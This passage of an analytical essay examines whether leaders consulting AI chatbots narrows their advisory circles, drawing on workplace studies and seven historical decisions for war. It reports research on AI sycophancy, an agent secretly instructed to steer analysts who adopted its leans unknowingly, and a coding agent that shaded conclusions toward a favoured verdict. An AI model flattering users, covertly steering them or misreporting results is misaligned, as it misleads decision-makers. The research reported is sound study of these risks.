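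Dillon and colleagues think the workers changed what they could change alone. Anyone can read their email faster, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it, and few colleagues had Copilot. This constraint is much weaker for heads of government, who can cancel a meeting without anyone's agreement and have staff to rearrange the day around the cancellation.

More recent work finds that AI users have more contact with colleagues. *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026) analysed 13 months of data on more than 12,000 workers whose organisation introduced Copilot in stages, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. AI users spent more time collaborating and dealt with more colleagues. They also concentrated more of their time on people with whom they already had strong ties. Collaboration may have increased partly because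 people have to interpret AI output, check it and get others to accept it.

A randomised trial of 316 employees in 42 teams points the same way. After three months, AI users had become more central in their colleagues' collaboration and knowledge networks, according to *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. A revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, attributes this to time that AI freed up and to users becoming more useful as sources of knowledge.

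A president who followed the pattern in Rizzo's two findings would talk to more people overall but rely more on a few confidants, who are the people least likely to tell the president anything new. The advisory circle could grow while influence shifted to those confidants.

Records of contact also don't show what people talked about. Dillon and colleagues could see how much time workers spent in meetings, but not what anyone said there. An engineer might exchange more messages than ever while taking every hard question to a chatbot. That would reconcile the records with the surveys, though nobody has shown that this happened. A leader's diary has the same weakness, because it can list a full day of meetings even if the leader never raised in them a question they had asked a chatbot.

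*Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial now under way, will compare how often, and when in their work, people with and without AI consult teammates and supervisors. Researchers at Georgetown and Oxford registered it to run from July 2026 to February 2027. Castro, in *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations*, plans to study which conversations remain essential after a bank in Uganda gives some of its branches a custom AI tool. Both studies concern people who consult their equals or superiors, whereas a head of government consults subordinates. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on people at the top of an organisation.

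### What could keep advisers in the room

Secrecy rules limit what a leader can ask a commercial chatbot. Officials may not paste intelligence reports into one, and without them it can say little about where a particular missile battery is tonight, so the leader still has to ask a person. But an American president has wide authority over classified information and could decide that the rule doesn't apply, and some important questions can be answered without secret information. Trump's reported question to Grok about Maduro revealed the plan without quoting any documents. The limit also disappears when a government runs an AI on its own secure network.

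Conversations with a chatbot can also become public, as Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history did. They may leave a written record, which a phone call to a trusted friend usually doesn't. A leader who notices this may go back to asking people, but probably only the few who can be relied on to keep quiet.

Political cover is harder for AI to replace. A prime minister whose coalition partners could bring the government down has to consult them whatever advice a chatbot gives, and a president who wants support in Congress needs well-known supporters. In the worked example, the leader who ignores dissent keeps consulting advisers if the value of cover doubles. Leaders who are secure in office need less cover, so AI should narrow their circles more. But leaders who consult people for cover may tell them about a plan only after it is settled, when they want endorsement more than advice.

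The workplace studies also mostly concern the person who needs help, whereas in government advisers start much of the contact. Intelligence agencies brief leaders on a schedule, ministers put items on the cabinet agenda, and a worried general can request a meeting. A leader who has stopped asking for advice still has to turn these people away, and doing so openly offends people who, in Saunders's theory, can make a war politically damaging.

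AI may also make consulting people easier. If staff can produce an options paper in an hour instead of three days, a leader can ask for six and discuss them with the people who wrote them. Dillon and colleagues point out that when a task gets easier, people may spend less time on it or do more of it, and that theory alone can't predict which. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. In the worked example, the leader who ignores dissent consults the adviser again when the cost of asking falls from 5 to 3, because the adviser's remaining value is 3.2.

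Governments could instead use the savings to employ fewer people. A national security adviser who has cut the staff, as the Trump administration did, can use AI to help those who remain produce as many option papers as before. The leader would then receive the same number of papers, but fewer people who might object would have worked on them.

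## What an AI adviser replaces and what it leaves out

In the worked example, an AI's answers counted as equal to a share of an adviser's. Whether a leader loses anything by asking the AI instead depends on which of the adviser's jobs it takes over and how well the advisers it displaces were doing them.

### Good forecasts without inside knowledge

As a source of information, AI now does about as well as the best outside forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's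 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). Their lead in spring 2025 was 20 points per question.

A prime minister who wants the odds that a ceasefire will last the month therefore has little reason to prefer a clever human generalist to an AI. But the professionals in that comparison, like the AI, had no access to intercepted phone calls or an ambassador's notes from a private dinner. The tie shows how AI compares with a very good reader of the news, not with a chief of the defence staff, who knows things that neither team could look up.

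Contest questions are also written in advance, precisely enough that everyone will later agree on what happened. Leaders have to come up with their own questions, and an expert often helps most by changing the question. If Trump had asked a desk officer how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, the officer might have replied that the generals mattered more than the crowds.

An AI on a government's secure network could read the intelligence reports, which would close part of the gap. It would still lack anything nobody had written down, such as a general's private suspicion that his own staff has inflated the readiness figures. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) point out that the agency that develops and owns such a system would gain power over decisions, because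 the system would reflect its developers' assumptions. The agencies with the most money are likely to build the most capable systems, which in Washington could well mean the Defense Department. A president who replaced several departments' briefings with that one system would be getting mostly the Pentagon's view, without an officer in the room to make that obvious.

An AI adviser's good record can encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors from over-reliance when the system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A leader who has watched an AI get ten predictions right has less reason to check the eleventh, which may depend on secret information the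 AI lacks.

### The leader's own view, returned

Yarhi-Milo, dean of Columbia University's school of international affairs, studies how leaders decide on the use of force. She warned in TIME on 8 November 2026 that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them. Part of a human adviser's job is to object.

Leaders rarely ask neutral questions. "How can we make the most of the welcome our troops will get?" assumes that the troops will be welcomed, and a system that tends to agree with its users will accept that premise and support it with history, figures and orderly reasons. The leader may then count the answer as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats the leader's own. Courtiers have always flattered rulers, but rulers know what courtiers want and can allow for it. A chatbot has no promotion to win, so its agreement looks disinterested.

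Her earlier work suggests that leaders would be receptive. Discussing the long journeys leaders make to size each other up in person, she told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that their own intuition sometimes influences them more than intelligence reports do. A president who flies home convinced that the other side is bluffing will put that conviction into the question, and the AI, with no access to the meeting, will have no evidence against it. A foreign minister who sat in on the talks might have some.

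In October 2026, after South Korean President Lee Jae Myung posted an AI answer, Na Kyung-won, a legislator from the main opposition party, got an opposing one from Gemini. Han reported that her answer warned that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the two agency heads' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. Na accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response.

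She may be right, though the same criticism could apply to her own question. Besides framing, random variation is a possible cause. Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted in a Carnegie analysis, which Han cites, that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions. To tell the two causes apart, someone would have to run both politicians' prompts many times. Either cause is a problem for a leader who asks only once.

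The two answers also don't strictly contradict each other. The agency heads' attendance could be constitutional and still endanger their neutrality. A competent government lawyer would probably have told either politician both things, whereas Lee and Na each got only the answer that suited them.

### Peers against ChatGPT

José Parra-Moyano and colleagues compared consulting colleagues with consulting a chatbot in an experiment that *Harvard Business Review* published in 2025. They showed more than 300 managers and executives a recent price chart for shares in the chip maker Nvidia and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month ahead. They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to any peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

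The two groups started with similar expectations. After consulting ChatGPT, executives raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20 (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, and the peer groups' second forecasts more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups became less likely to do so.

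The researchers suggest several reasons. ChatGPT had no live market data and probably extended Nvidia's past rise into the future. Its detailed, confident answers impressed people. Executives in a group did not want to look naive, so they pulled back from extreme forecasts. The risk of embarrassment is one reason leaders hesitate to ask advisers, but here it seems to have improved people's judgement.

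The accuracy result is weaker than it first appears because all the participants forecast the same share over the same month. The experiment therefore contains only one outcome, however many executives took part. If Nvidia had jumped that month, the ChatGPT users' higher forecasts would have looked better than those of the peer groups. The overconfidence result does not depend on what the share did, and it is more worrying for decisions about war. The experiment also had no group that consulted both ChatGPT and colleagues, which is how most governments would say they intend to use AI.

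### A coin flip inside the analysis

Unlike that experiment with ChatGPT, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) controlled what the AI recommended. The study recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy has caused, to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know what its advisory service for farms had achieved, and whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it.

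Four choices of method came up along the way, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. The participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify no data and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

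On the four choices of method, the analysts went with the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. Fifty per cent would have meant no influence. The researchers estimated four effects:

| What the agent's lean changed | Size of the effect | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Which method the analyst chose | 72 points | No |
| Whether the analyst abandoned a side already taken | 53 points | No |
| Which final recommendation the analyst made | 17 points | Possibly |
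| Whether the recommendation went against the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | Possibly |

The figure of 72 is the difference between 86 and 14 per cent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that years of research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect anyone.

Pushing the analysts directly toward a recommendation had a modest effect that might be due to chance. But the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This is probably because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent before it would extend the service, and the choice of measure could move the estimate above or below that threshold. In a ministry, an AI could determine whether a strike looked acceptable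 just by picking the baseline for a casualty estimate.

Afterwards most participants could correctly say what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A minister who questioned an analyst like this would hear the agent's arguments presented confidently as the analyst's own.

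Yarhi-Milo worries that leaders get their own assumptions back. These analysts instead took over an agent's assumptions and regarded the result as mostly their own. Agents can bring such assumptions without any coin flip. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that start a task with strong beliefs that the user never supplied and would find hard to anticipate. A president could get back their own view on whether to strike and, in the same conversation, take over an agent's assumptions about how to count an enemy's working air defences, because presidents usually have firm views on the first question and none on the second. An unnoticed lean could be especially dangerous on this subject because language models have escalated readily in some war games. League and Dawson consider the reasons unknown in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026).

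The experiment has limits. The researchers instructed the agent to advocate, and an agent without that instruction might press less hard. According to KIberblick, they registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Because both answers to each question were defensible, analysts lost no accuracy by going along with the agent. Deferring to a capable assistant on a close decision is often sensible, and it becomes a problem mainly when everyone believes a person made the decision.

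### An adviser with no job to lose

The argument for consulting AI starts by comparing it with the advisers leaders actually have, and most circles contain few people like George Ball. Officials who contradict a leader risk their posts, and those who keep them learn to soften their advice. Some leaders choose people who will agree from the start. An AI has no post to lose, and unless the product remembers its user's preferences, a leader's displeasure with one answer won't soften the next. For a leader surrounded by loyalists, even a mildly critical chatbot may be the most candid adviser available. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* raises the question about a specific war.

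Chivvis and Kavanagh convened technology and regional experts and gave them an imagined crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. They concluded that an AI assistant could work against groupthink. It could challenge leaders' assumptions, attack the preferred strategy as an opponent would, and check that nobody had overlooked a major alternative. It could also offset the tendency of tired people in a hurry to fix on the first option they hear and give too much weight to the last thing they hear.

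Their experts did not defer to the AI, either. Offered a hypothetical system that proposed military options and predicted the consequences, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they weighed its output against the views of the people around the table. They questioned it as they would another adviser they did not yet trust, which slowed the discussion. A leader consulting AI alone is in a very different situation, but this shows that AI can slow a decision when several people receive its answer together.

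AI may also argue an objection more persuasively than a human adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted people's attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than a representative sample of British online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament did. If Ball's paper failed partly because it left Johnson unmoved, a more persuasive version might have done better.

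IT之家 reports that in the farming experiment, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. People also reject good advice from machines. Kahn and colleagues recount that when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

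It takes very little effort to turn an AI toward restraint. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model play eight countries in a simulated crisis. When they added a short instruction to reflect on de-escalation, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. They tested one model, in a game with a fixed menu of moves, but the result is encouraging.

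A weakness of the optimistic case is that somebody has to instruct the AI to argue against the leader's plan. Leaders who want to hear the case against a war can already find a person to make it, and leaders who don't want to hear it won't ask an AI for it and could just as easily ask for reasons to go further.

An argument that an AI makes on request is also poor evidence that its conclusion is right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI analysts opposing personas and the same data on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions, and still did after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes. A president who asks an AI to attack a plan will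 get a competent attack whether or not the plan is sound. If a general who hopes for promotion says the plan will fail, the president also learns that the general thought the warning was worth risking that promotion.

Groups can defer to AI too. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that people who trust a system too much may converge on its view, and one of their experts compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst who thinks the AI knows everything will hesitate to contradict it. The effect is harder to see if every department uses the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this shared use algorithmic monoculture and argue that it reduces the variety of thinking that lets some people notice what the model misses. A president might then consult as many ministers as ever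 but receive papers that all lean the same way, with each minister sincerely believing the view to be the department's own.

### Checking that a plan is lawful and workable

Reviewing a plan looks like a good job for AI, since much of it is comparing documents with rules. Lee's office described his use of Gemini as a check on legal facts. An AI can go through a statute or a fuel timetable faster than any official, and fatigue won't make it skip the annexes.

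A reviewer is useful only if its standard stays the same when the answer is inconvenient. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave two coding agents a prompt that favoured a verdict supporting the hypothesis under study. One agent's numerical estimates barely changed, but it nearly always wrote that the hypothesis was supported. In one run it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary statistic it used, then chose the looser rule. It also planned less explicitly beforehand, so readers had fewer stated criteria to judge it by. A leader who read only the conclusion would not know that the estimates had barely changed.

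Human lawyers can also be accommodating, and governments have long known how to find one who is. But a legal adviser who has told a president that a strike would be unlawful has usually done so in writing, and colleagues know about it. Going to a second lawyer means explaining what was wrong with the first. A leader who gets an unwelcome answer from a chatbot can start again and show the cabinet only the last version.

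A professional adviser is also accountable for the work. Robert Hutchings chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2003 to 2005, after the decision to invade Iraq. The council draws up joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. In a passage reproduced by AEI, a Washington think tank, he wrote that he could not hold himself accountable for the war, on which he had no say, but did hold himself accountable for "telling truth to power". He also felt bound to protect his subordinates so that they could do the same. Working in such an office gets people into the habit of delivering bad news. If AI does the office's work, the next president will have fewer people with that habit, however good the reports are.

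### The people who carry out the order and share the blame

Consulting an AI instead of officials doesn't take away their power to refuse an order, because people still have to carry it out. In 1983, a computerised early-warning system reported an American missile launch to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer monitoring it. He judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it up (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). Petrov wasn't in anyone's advisory circle, but he could stop the process because the warning had to go through him. A leader who asks a chatbot about strategy doesn't remove people like him.

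AI might even make officers warier. In two large simulations with military and policy professionals, the researcher Whyte compared crises with no AI, with AI as a support tool and with AI in charge of decisions. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was a support tool, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis, according to Virginia Commonwealth University. Neither condition matches a leader's private chatbot session, because the officers who receive the order may not know the session took place. They will probably assume that the usual people reviewed the plan, which gives them a good reason to obey.

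Companies also train their chatbots to decline some requests, which resembles a human adviser's refusal. But the company sets those rules in advance for millions of users, without knowing a particular leader's plan, and a head of government can switch to a competitor's product or have one built.

Providing political cover is the part of an adviser's job that AI is least able to do, although the Kissinger comparison suggests it could provide some. "The system agreed" might carry weight with cabinet members who think the AI is nearly infallible. But if the war went badly, that protection would end, and the leader would also have to answer for relying on the AI.

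### When the AI would be the better adviser

The two sides are partly arguing about different leaders. A leader who replaces outspoken advisers with AI gains speed and secrecy but loses inside knowledge and objections that people took some personal risk to make. A leader who replaces advisers who only agree loses much less and may gain the only critical reading the plan ever gets. But leaders who choose loyalists generally do so because they dislike criticism, and AI's benefit depends on their asking for criticism. AI is most likely to help leaders whose circles are weak for other reasons, such as a new prime minister who inherited a thin staff or the leader of a small state with few specialists on a distant war.

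The order in which leaders form a view and consult an AI also matters. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could present the strongest arguments on both sides, or ask users for their position before offering its own. Asking first would protect users from adopting the agent's leaning, but a system prone to sycophancy could then agree with whatever they said. Leaders could avoid both problems by writing down their view before consulting the AI and leaving it out of the prompt. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend getting a first assessment from the AI and then having a team debate it, which works only if the team members haven't all used the same AI to prepare.

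Training may help people judge how much to rely on AI. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. Compared with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries, the cadets better matched their reliance on the algorithm to its merits. West Point teaches cadets to work with AI, but the researchers can't prove that this teaching caused the difference. Target identification also has a right answer, which decisions about war usually lack. Heads of government take office without such training, and nobody on their staff can require it.

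## Who was consulted before seven wars

Leaders were shutting people out of decisions about war long before they could consult an AI. Seven cases, from Japan in 1941 to Iran in 2026, show how they did it and what the excluded people could have told them. In six, the leader relied on a small circle, while Japan's government held formal conferences at every step. The cases show who tends to be missing from a small circle, and why. They can't show whether small circles make war more likely, because all seven ended in war, unlike the Cuban missile crisis.

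### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The next day the British cabinet agreed to use force if nothing else worked. An Egypt Committee of ministers took charge of the military preparations and the diplomacy. The prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted to limit it to "the narrowest possible circle", but Peter Hennessy's *The Colonel and the Drawing Room* (1996) reports that 22 ministers attended at one time or another, along with about two dozen officers, civil servants and secretaries.

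Eden made the crucial decision outside the Egypt Committee. On 14 October two French visitors came to Chequers, his country residence, with a plan. Israel would attack Egypt, and Britain and France would then occupy the canal, supposedly to separate the two armies. The committee stopped meeting at about this time and did not resume until early November.

The foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, was in New York negotiating a settlement with his Egyptian counterpart. Eden called him home and took him to Paris on 16 October to see the French prime minister and foreign minister, with no officials present. The British ambassador in Paris, the future Lord Gladwyn, met them at the airport, and Eden told him in the car that he could not attend the meeting. According to *An oral history of Suez* (Hennessy, 1987), Gladwyn wrote Lloyd a furious letter and thought about leaving, but stayed because resigning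 "wouldn't have done any good for anybody".

British, French and Israeli representatives settled the plan in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris, between 22 and 24 October. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim 1997) reconstructs the talks from the participants' diaries and memoirs. Eden briefed Patrick Dean, the Foreign Office official who signed for Britain, for fifteen minutes before breakfast on the day of the signing. Eden was dismayed to learn that a written agreement existed and sent Dean back to Paris to have the copies destroyed. The French and Israelis refused, and the Israeli copy survived. During that visit, the French left Dean and a colleague locked in a reception room at their foreign ministry for hours, because the ministry's staff knew nothing about Sèvres.

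How much the cabinet knew is disputed. A file described in The National Archives' *Potential action by British Government in the wake of the Suez crisis* (1956) shows that ministers had complained in August that they weren't hearing enough about the committee's military decisions. On 23 October Eden's cabinet heard of "secret conversations" in Paris with the Israelis, and two days later Eden warned them that people might accuse Britain of collusion. Hennessy thinks they had heard enough to start asking questions. Robert Shepherd, a biographer of one of the ministers, argues that Eden misled them by presenting an agreed plan as only a contingency. Either way, the cabinet discussed Suez without examining the plan it was about to carry out.

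People outside the circle had relevant legal and diplomatic knowledge. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, saw no legal justification for the operation and wrote to the attorney general that the government should have consulted its law officers. The attorney general had already written to Lloyd on 1 November, when British aircraft were bombing Egypt, that he was "troubled about the legal basis for the action". The blog Head of Legal (2017) reproduced both letters. The future Lord Sherfield, ambassador in Washington until that October, had warned that President Dwight Eisenhower would not condone force.

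Eden had ignored Sherfield's warnings. The chancellor, Harold Macmillan, led the cabinet in calling off the operation on 6 November, when the pound was collapsing, American ships were harassing the invasion fleet and Washington was blocking British access to the International Monetary Fund.

### Afghanistan, 1979

The Soviet leadership twice considered sending troops to Afghanistan in 1979 and reached opposite conclusions. In March, after a mutiny in the city of Herat, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, argued for three days and decided against intervention. Declassified minutes show that the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spoke against it.

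In December a much smaller group considered the question. Aleksandr Lyakhovsky, a Soviet general and historian of the war, described the meetings in *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* (2007). On 8 December the ailing party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in his office with Andropov, Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov. They provisionally agreed to remove the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and to send troops if necessary.

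Two days later Ustinov told the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, to assemble 75,000 to 80,000 men. Ogarkov objected that this was too few to stabilise the country and that the plan was reckless. Ustinov asked whether he meant to teach the Politburo its business. Ogarkov tried again that day in front of Brezhnev, warning that the invasion would turn the Islamic world against Moscow, and Andropov told him to stick to military matters. Ogarkov's deputies shared his doubts.

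The formal decision of 12 December is a single handwritten page that approves "measures" in "A", meaning Afghanistan, and does not mention troops. Several Politburo members signed it afterwards. The premier, Alexei Kosygin, who had argued against intervention in March, was absent and did not sign.

The smaller circle does not fully explain the change. Andropov and Gromyko took part both times and changed their minds. Amin had overthrown and killed the Afghan leader Moscow preferred, and Andropov had come to suspect that Amin would turn to the Americans. But in December nobody who still held the March view was able to make the others respond to it. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died before the last troops left in 1989.

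### Kuwait, 1990

Saddam Hussein kept the plan to invade Kuwait among a few relatives, aides and commanders, including his son-in-law Hussein Kamel and his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid. Historians have unusually direct evidence about his government because American forces captured its records in 2003. Kevin Woods used them for *The Mother of All Battles* (2008).

The Republican Guard, an elite force that answered to the presidency, carried out the invasion on 2 August. Leaders normally have to tell their generals about a war beforehand, but Saddam had built a second army and could avoid this check by leaving out the regular army's command. The regular army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, later said that he learned of the invasion from an officer at headquarters after the troops had crossed the border.

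Khazraji knew what condition the army was in after eight years of war with Iran. By his account, he warned that autumn that Iraq would lose to the coalition the United States was assembling, and Saddam replaced him in November. He told this story after he had defected, which gave him a motive to look prescient. He also probably would not have objected before the invasion, because contradicting Saddam could be fatal, and consulting more people helps little if they are afraid to speak.

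### Iraq, 2003

Two British inquiries examined how Tony Blair's government decided to join the American invasion of Iraq. The first, under Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, reported in 2004. The cabinet had discussed Iraq at 24 meetings in the year before the war, so nobody was formally excluded. But officials wrote good papers that never went to the cabinet, and ministers relied on oral briefings from Blair, the foreign secretary and the defence secretary. The cabinet committee on defence and overseas policy did not meet. The ministers, officials and officers closest to the issue did most of the work in about 25 smaller meetings. Butler's committee criticised "the informality and circumscribed character" of these procedures, because ministers who had not read the papers could hardly challenge the people who had.

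The Iraq Inquiry, under Sir John Chilcot, published its findings and many declassified documents in 2016. In July 2002 Tony Blair sent President George W. Bush a note that began, "I will be with you, whatever." Only his Downing Street staff saw it before he sent it.

Government lawyers again gave unwelcome advice. Sir Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, told the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that invading Iraq without a further UN resolution would be unlawful. Straw replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave Blair a long opinion that such a resolution was the safest course, though a reasonable case existed without one. The cabinet never received that opinion. Ten days later it got a short statement that left out the doubts. Goldsmith attended to take questions, but ministers showed little interest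 in asking any.

Concealing preparations also caused practical harm. Admiral Lord Boyce, then chief of the defence staff, told the inquiry that for months he could not discuss the operation with his head of logistics, because the government did not want visible preparations to undermine its diplomacy at the UN. Some soldiers went to war without the right body armour.

Before the Iraq War, the U.S. National Security Council met often, and the war plans went through many revisions. George Tenet, CIA director during the planning, wrote in his 2007 memoir that he knew of no serious debate within the administration over whether the Iraqi threat was imminent. The meetings dealt with how to fight the war, and no one put the decision to go to war on the agenda.

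Officials who had studied what would follow the invasion of Iraq had little influence. In January 2003 intelligence analysts warned that Iraqi society was deeply divided and that its factions might well fight one another, a warning the Senate intelligence committee disclosed in 2007. The State Department had spent about a year studying post-war Iraq. When Jay Garner, the retired general in charge of reconstruction, recruited the study's director, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told Garner to drop him.

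### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's archives are closed, so accounts of Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine depend on leaks, interviews and captured documents. In all of them, very few people knew of the decision beforehand. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion from a phone call a few hours before it began. When a businessman later asked him how Putin could have planned it with so few people, Lavrov replied that Putin had three advisers: Ivan the Terrible, Peter the Great and Catherine the Great.

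Putin had also spent much of the pandemic in isolation. Visitors had to quarantine before seeing him, which left him with a handful of security officials and old friends. On 21 February he consulted his Security Council in a televised session about whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and he called officials to a lectern one by one to agree. The head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions, and Putin corrected him. Nobody at the session discussed the invasion, which began three days later.

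The secrecy extended to the troops. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022) report in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* that a small group drew up the plan and that many units learned of it only shortly before they crossed the border. Drivers set out without enough fuel or food for a long fight.

Some of what the planners needed to know had already been published. On 3 February Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had served on the General Staff, argued in a Moscow military weekly that Ukraine's army would fight, that nobody would greet Russian soldiers with flowers, and that the West would send weapons. The officials who managed the economy apparently got no warning of the invasion either. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the central bank's reserves, much of which the bank might otherwise have moved.

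### Iran, 2026

Donald Trump went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 after shrinking the staff that normally prepares a president for such decisions. Three sources in CNN's June 2026 investigation, summarised in Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), estimated that the National Security Council had about 200 staff when he returned to office and less than half that by the time of the report. Other outlets put the starting number nearer 350, but administrations count differently, and some include the Situation Room and clerical staff. The council's Middle East section fell from ten people to five, according to IBTimes UK's *Conspiracy Theorist Laura Loomer Helped Thin Trump's Security Council*. A source in NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* said the cuts would leave the council about as large as it was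 at the end of Trump's first term.

The cuts to the National Security Council began in April 2025, when the activist Laura Loomer visited the Oval Office and urged Trump to remove particular staff members, and several lost their jobs, as Israel Hayom (2025) reported. Loomer claimed that the council was full of people who weren't loyal enough. In May the White House dismissed dozens more, among them the senior director for the Middle East and the director for Israel and Iran. Jewish Insider's *Top Middle East, Israel and Iran officials pushed out of NSC* (2025) described both as pro-Israel voices and noted that sceptics of American involvement in the region were gaining influence. The purge removed people who knew the region, including some who might have favoured a war with Iran, so it was not an attempt by hawks to clear out the war's opponents.

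Marco Rubio became national security adviser while remaining secretary of state, the first person to hold both posts at once since the 1970s. Kelly Adams-Smith, who managed the National Security Council's paper flow under Barack Obama, argues that no one can do both jobs. A national security adviser should be a neutral broker among the departments, and Rubio runs one of them. She thinks he acts mainly as a personal adviser in an informal group of relatives, envoys and business people that has displaced the interagency process.

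CNN named Rubio and Steve Witkoff, the president's special envoy, as the main figures in the small group Trump relied on over Iran. Military planners stayed "at arm's length" from the pre-war discussions and then abruptly had to move forces to the Middle East, according to passages quoted in AlterNet's *Trump took 'sledgehammer' to security council before Iran war*. *Two weeks of war*, by Cancryn, Atwood and colleagues, attributes part of the secrecy to fear of leaks. It quotes a senior official as saying that without the National Security Council's staff to pull agencies together, "the planning falls apart".

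The gaps showed immediately. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and also the lower-ranking figures American officials had hoped would replace him. The State Department kept most of its embassies in the region fully staffed until the war began. Two days after the first strikes, when most commercial flights had stopped, it told Americans in more than a dozen countries to leave. Iran halted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the US Navy was not ready to escort tankers.

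#### The case for a small council

Former officials who criticised the cuts also said that a smaller council has less bureaucracy and can act faster in a crisis. Ynet attributes this view to two former officials, and AlterNet to one. Pentagon officials have at times resented the council as a rival for their war-planning duties, particularly under Joe Biden, when it had well over 300 staff. Adams-Smith agrees that too large a staff takes over work that belongs to the departments. A staff without proper oversight can be worse, as in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's council staff ran secret operations of its own.

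The administration could also point to results. In June 2025, after the cuts, American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran and Israel agreed to a ceasefire within days, as Fox News noted in an article on the smaller council. The capture of Nicolás Maduro followed in January 2026. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, cited the administration's earlier operations as proof that its planning worked and said the president did not need "layers and layers of bureaucrats providing papers to him".

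But those operations lasted hours or days, and a small group with good military planners can manage a raid. A war involves allies, shipping, oil reserves and stranded citizens, and no single department handles all of these. The earlier successes probably also misled the people involved. Iran had done little after the strikes of 2025, and Cancryn and colleagues report that this reassured some officials that Iran would not close the strait.

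#### The warnings Trump received

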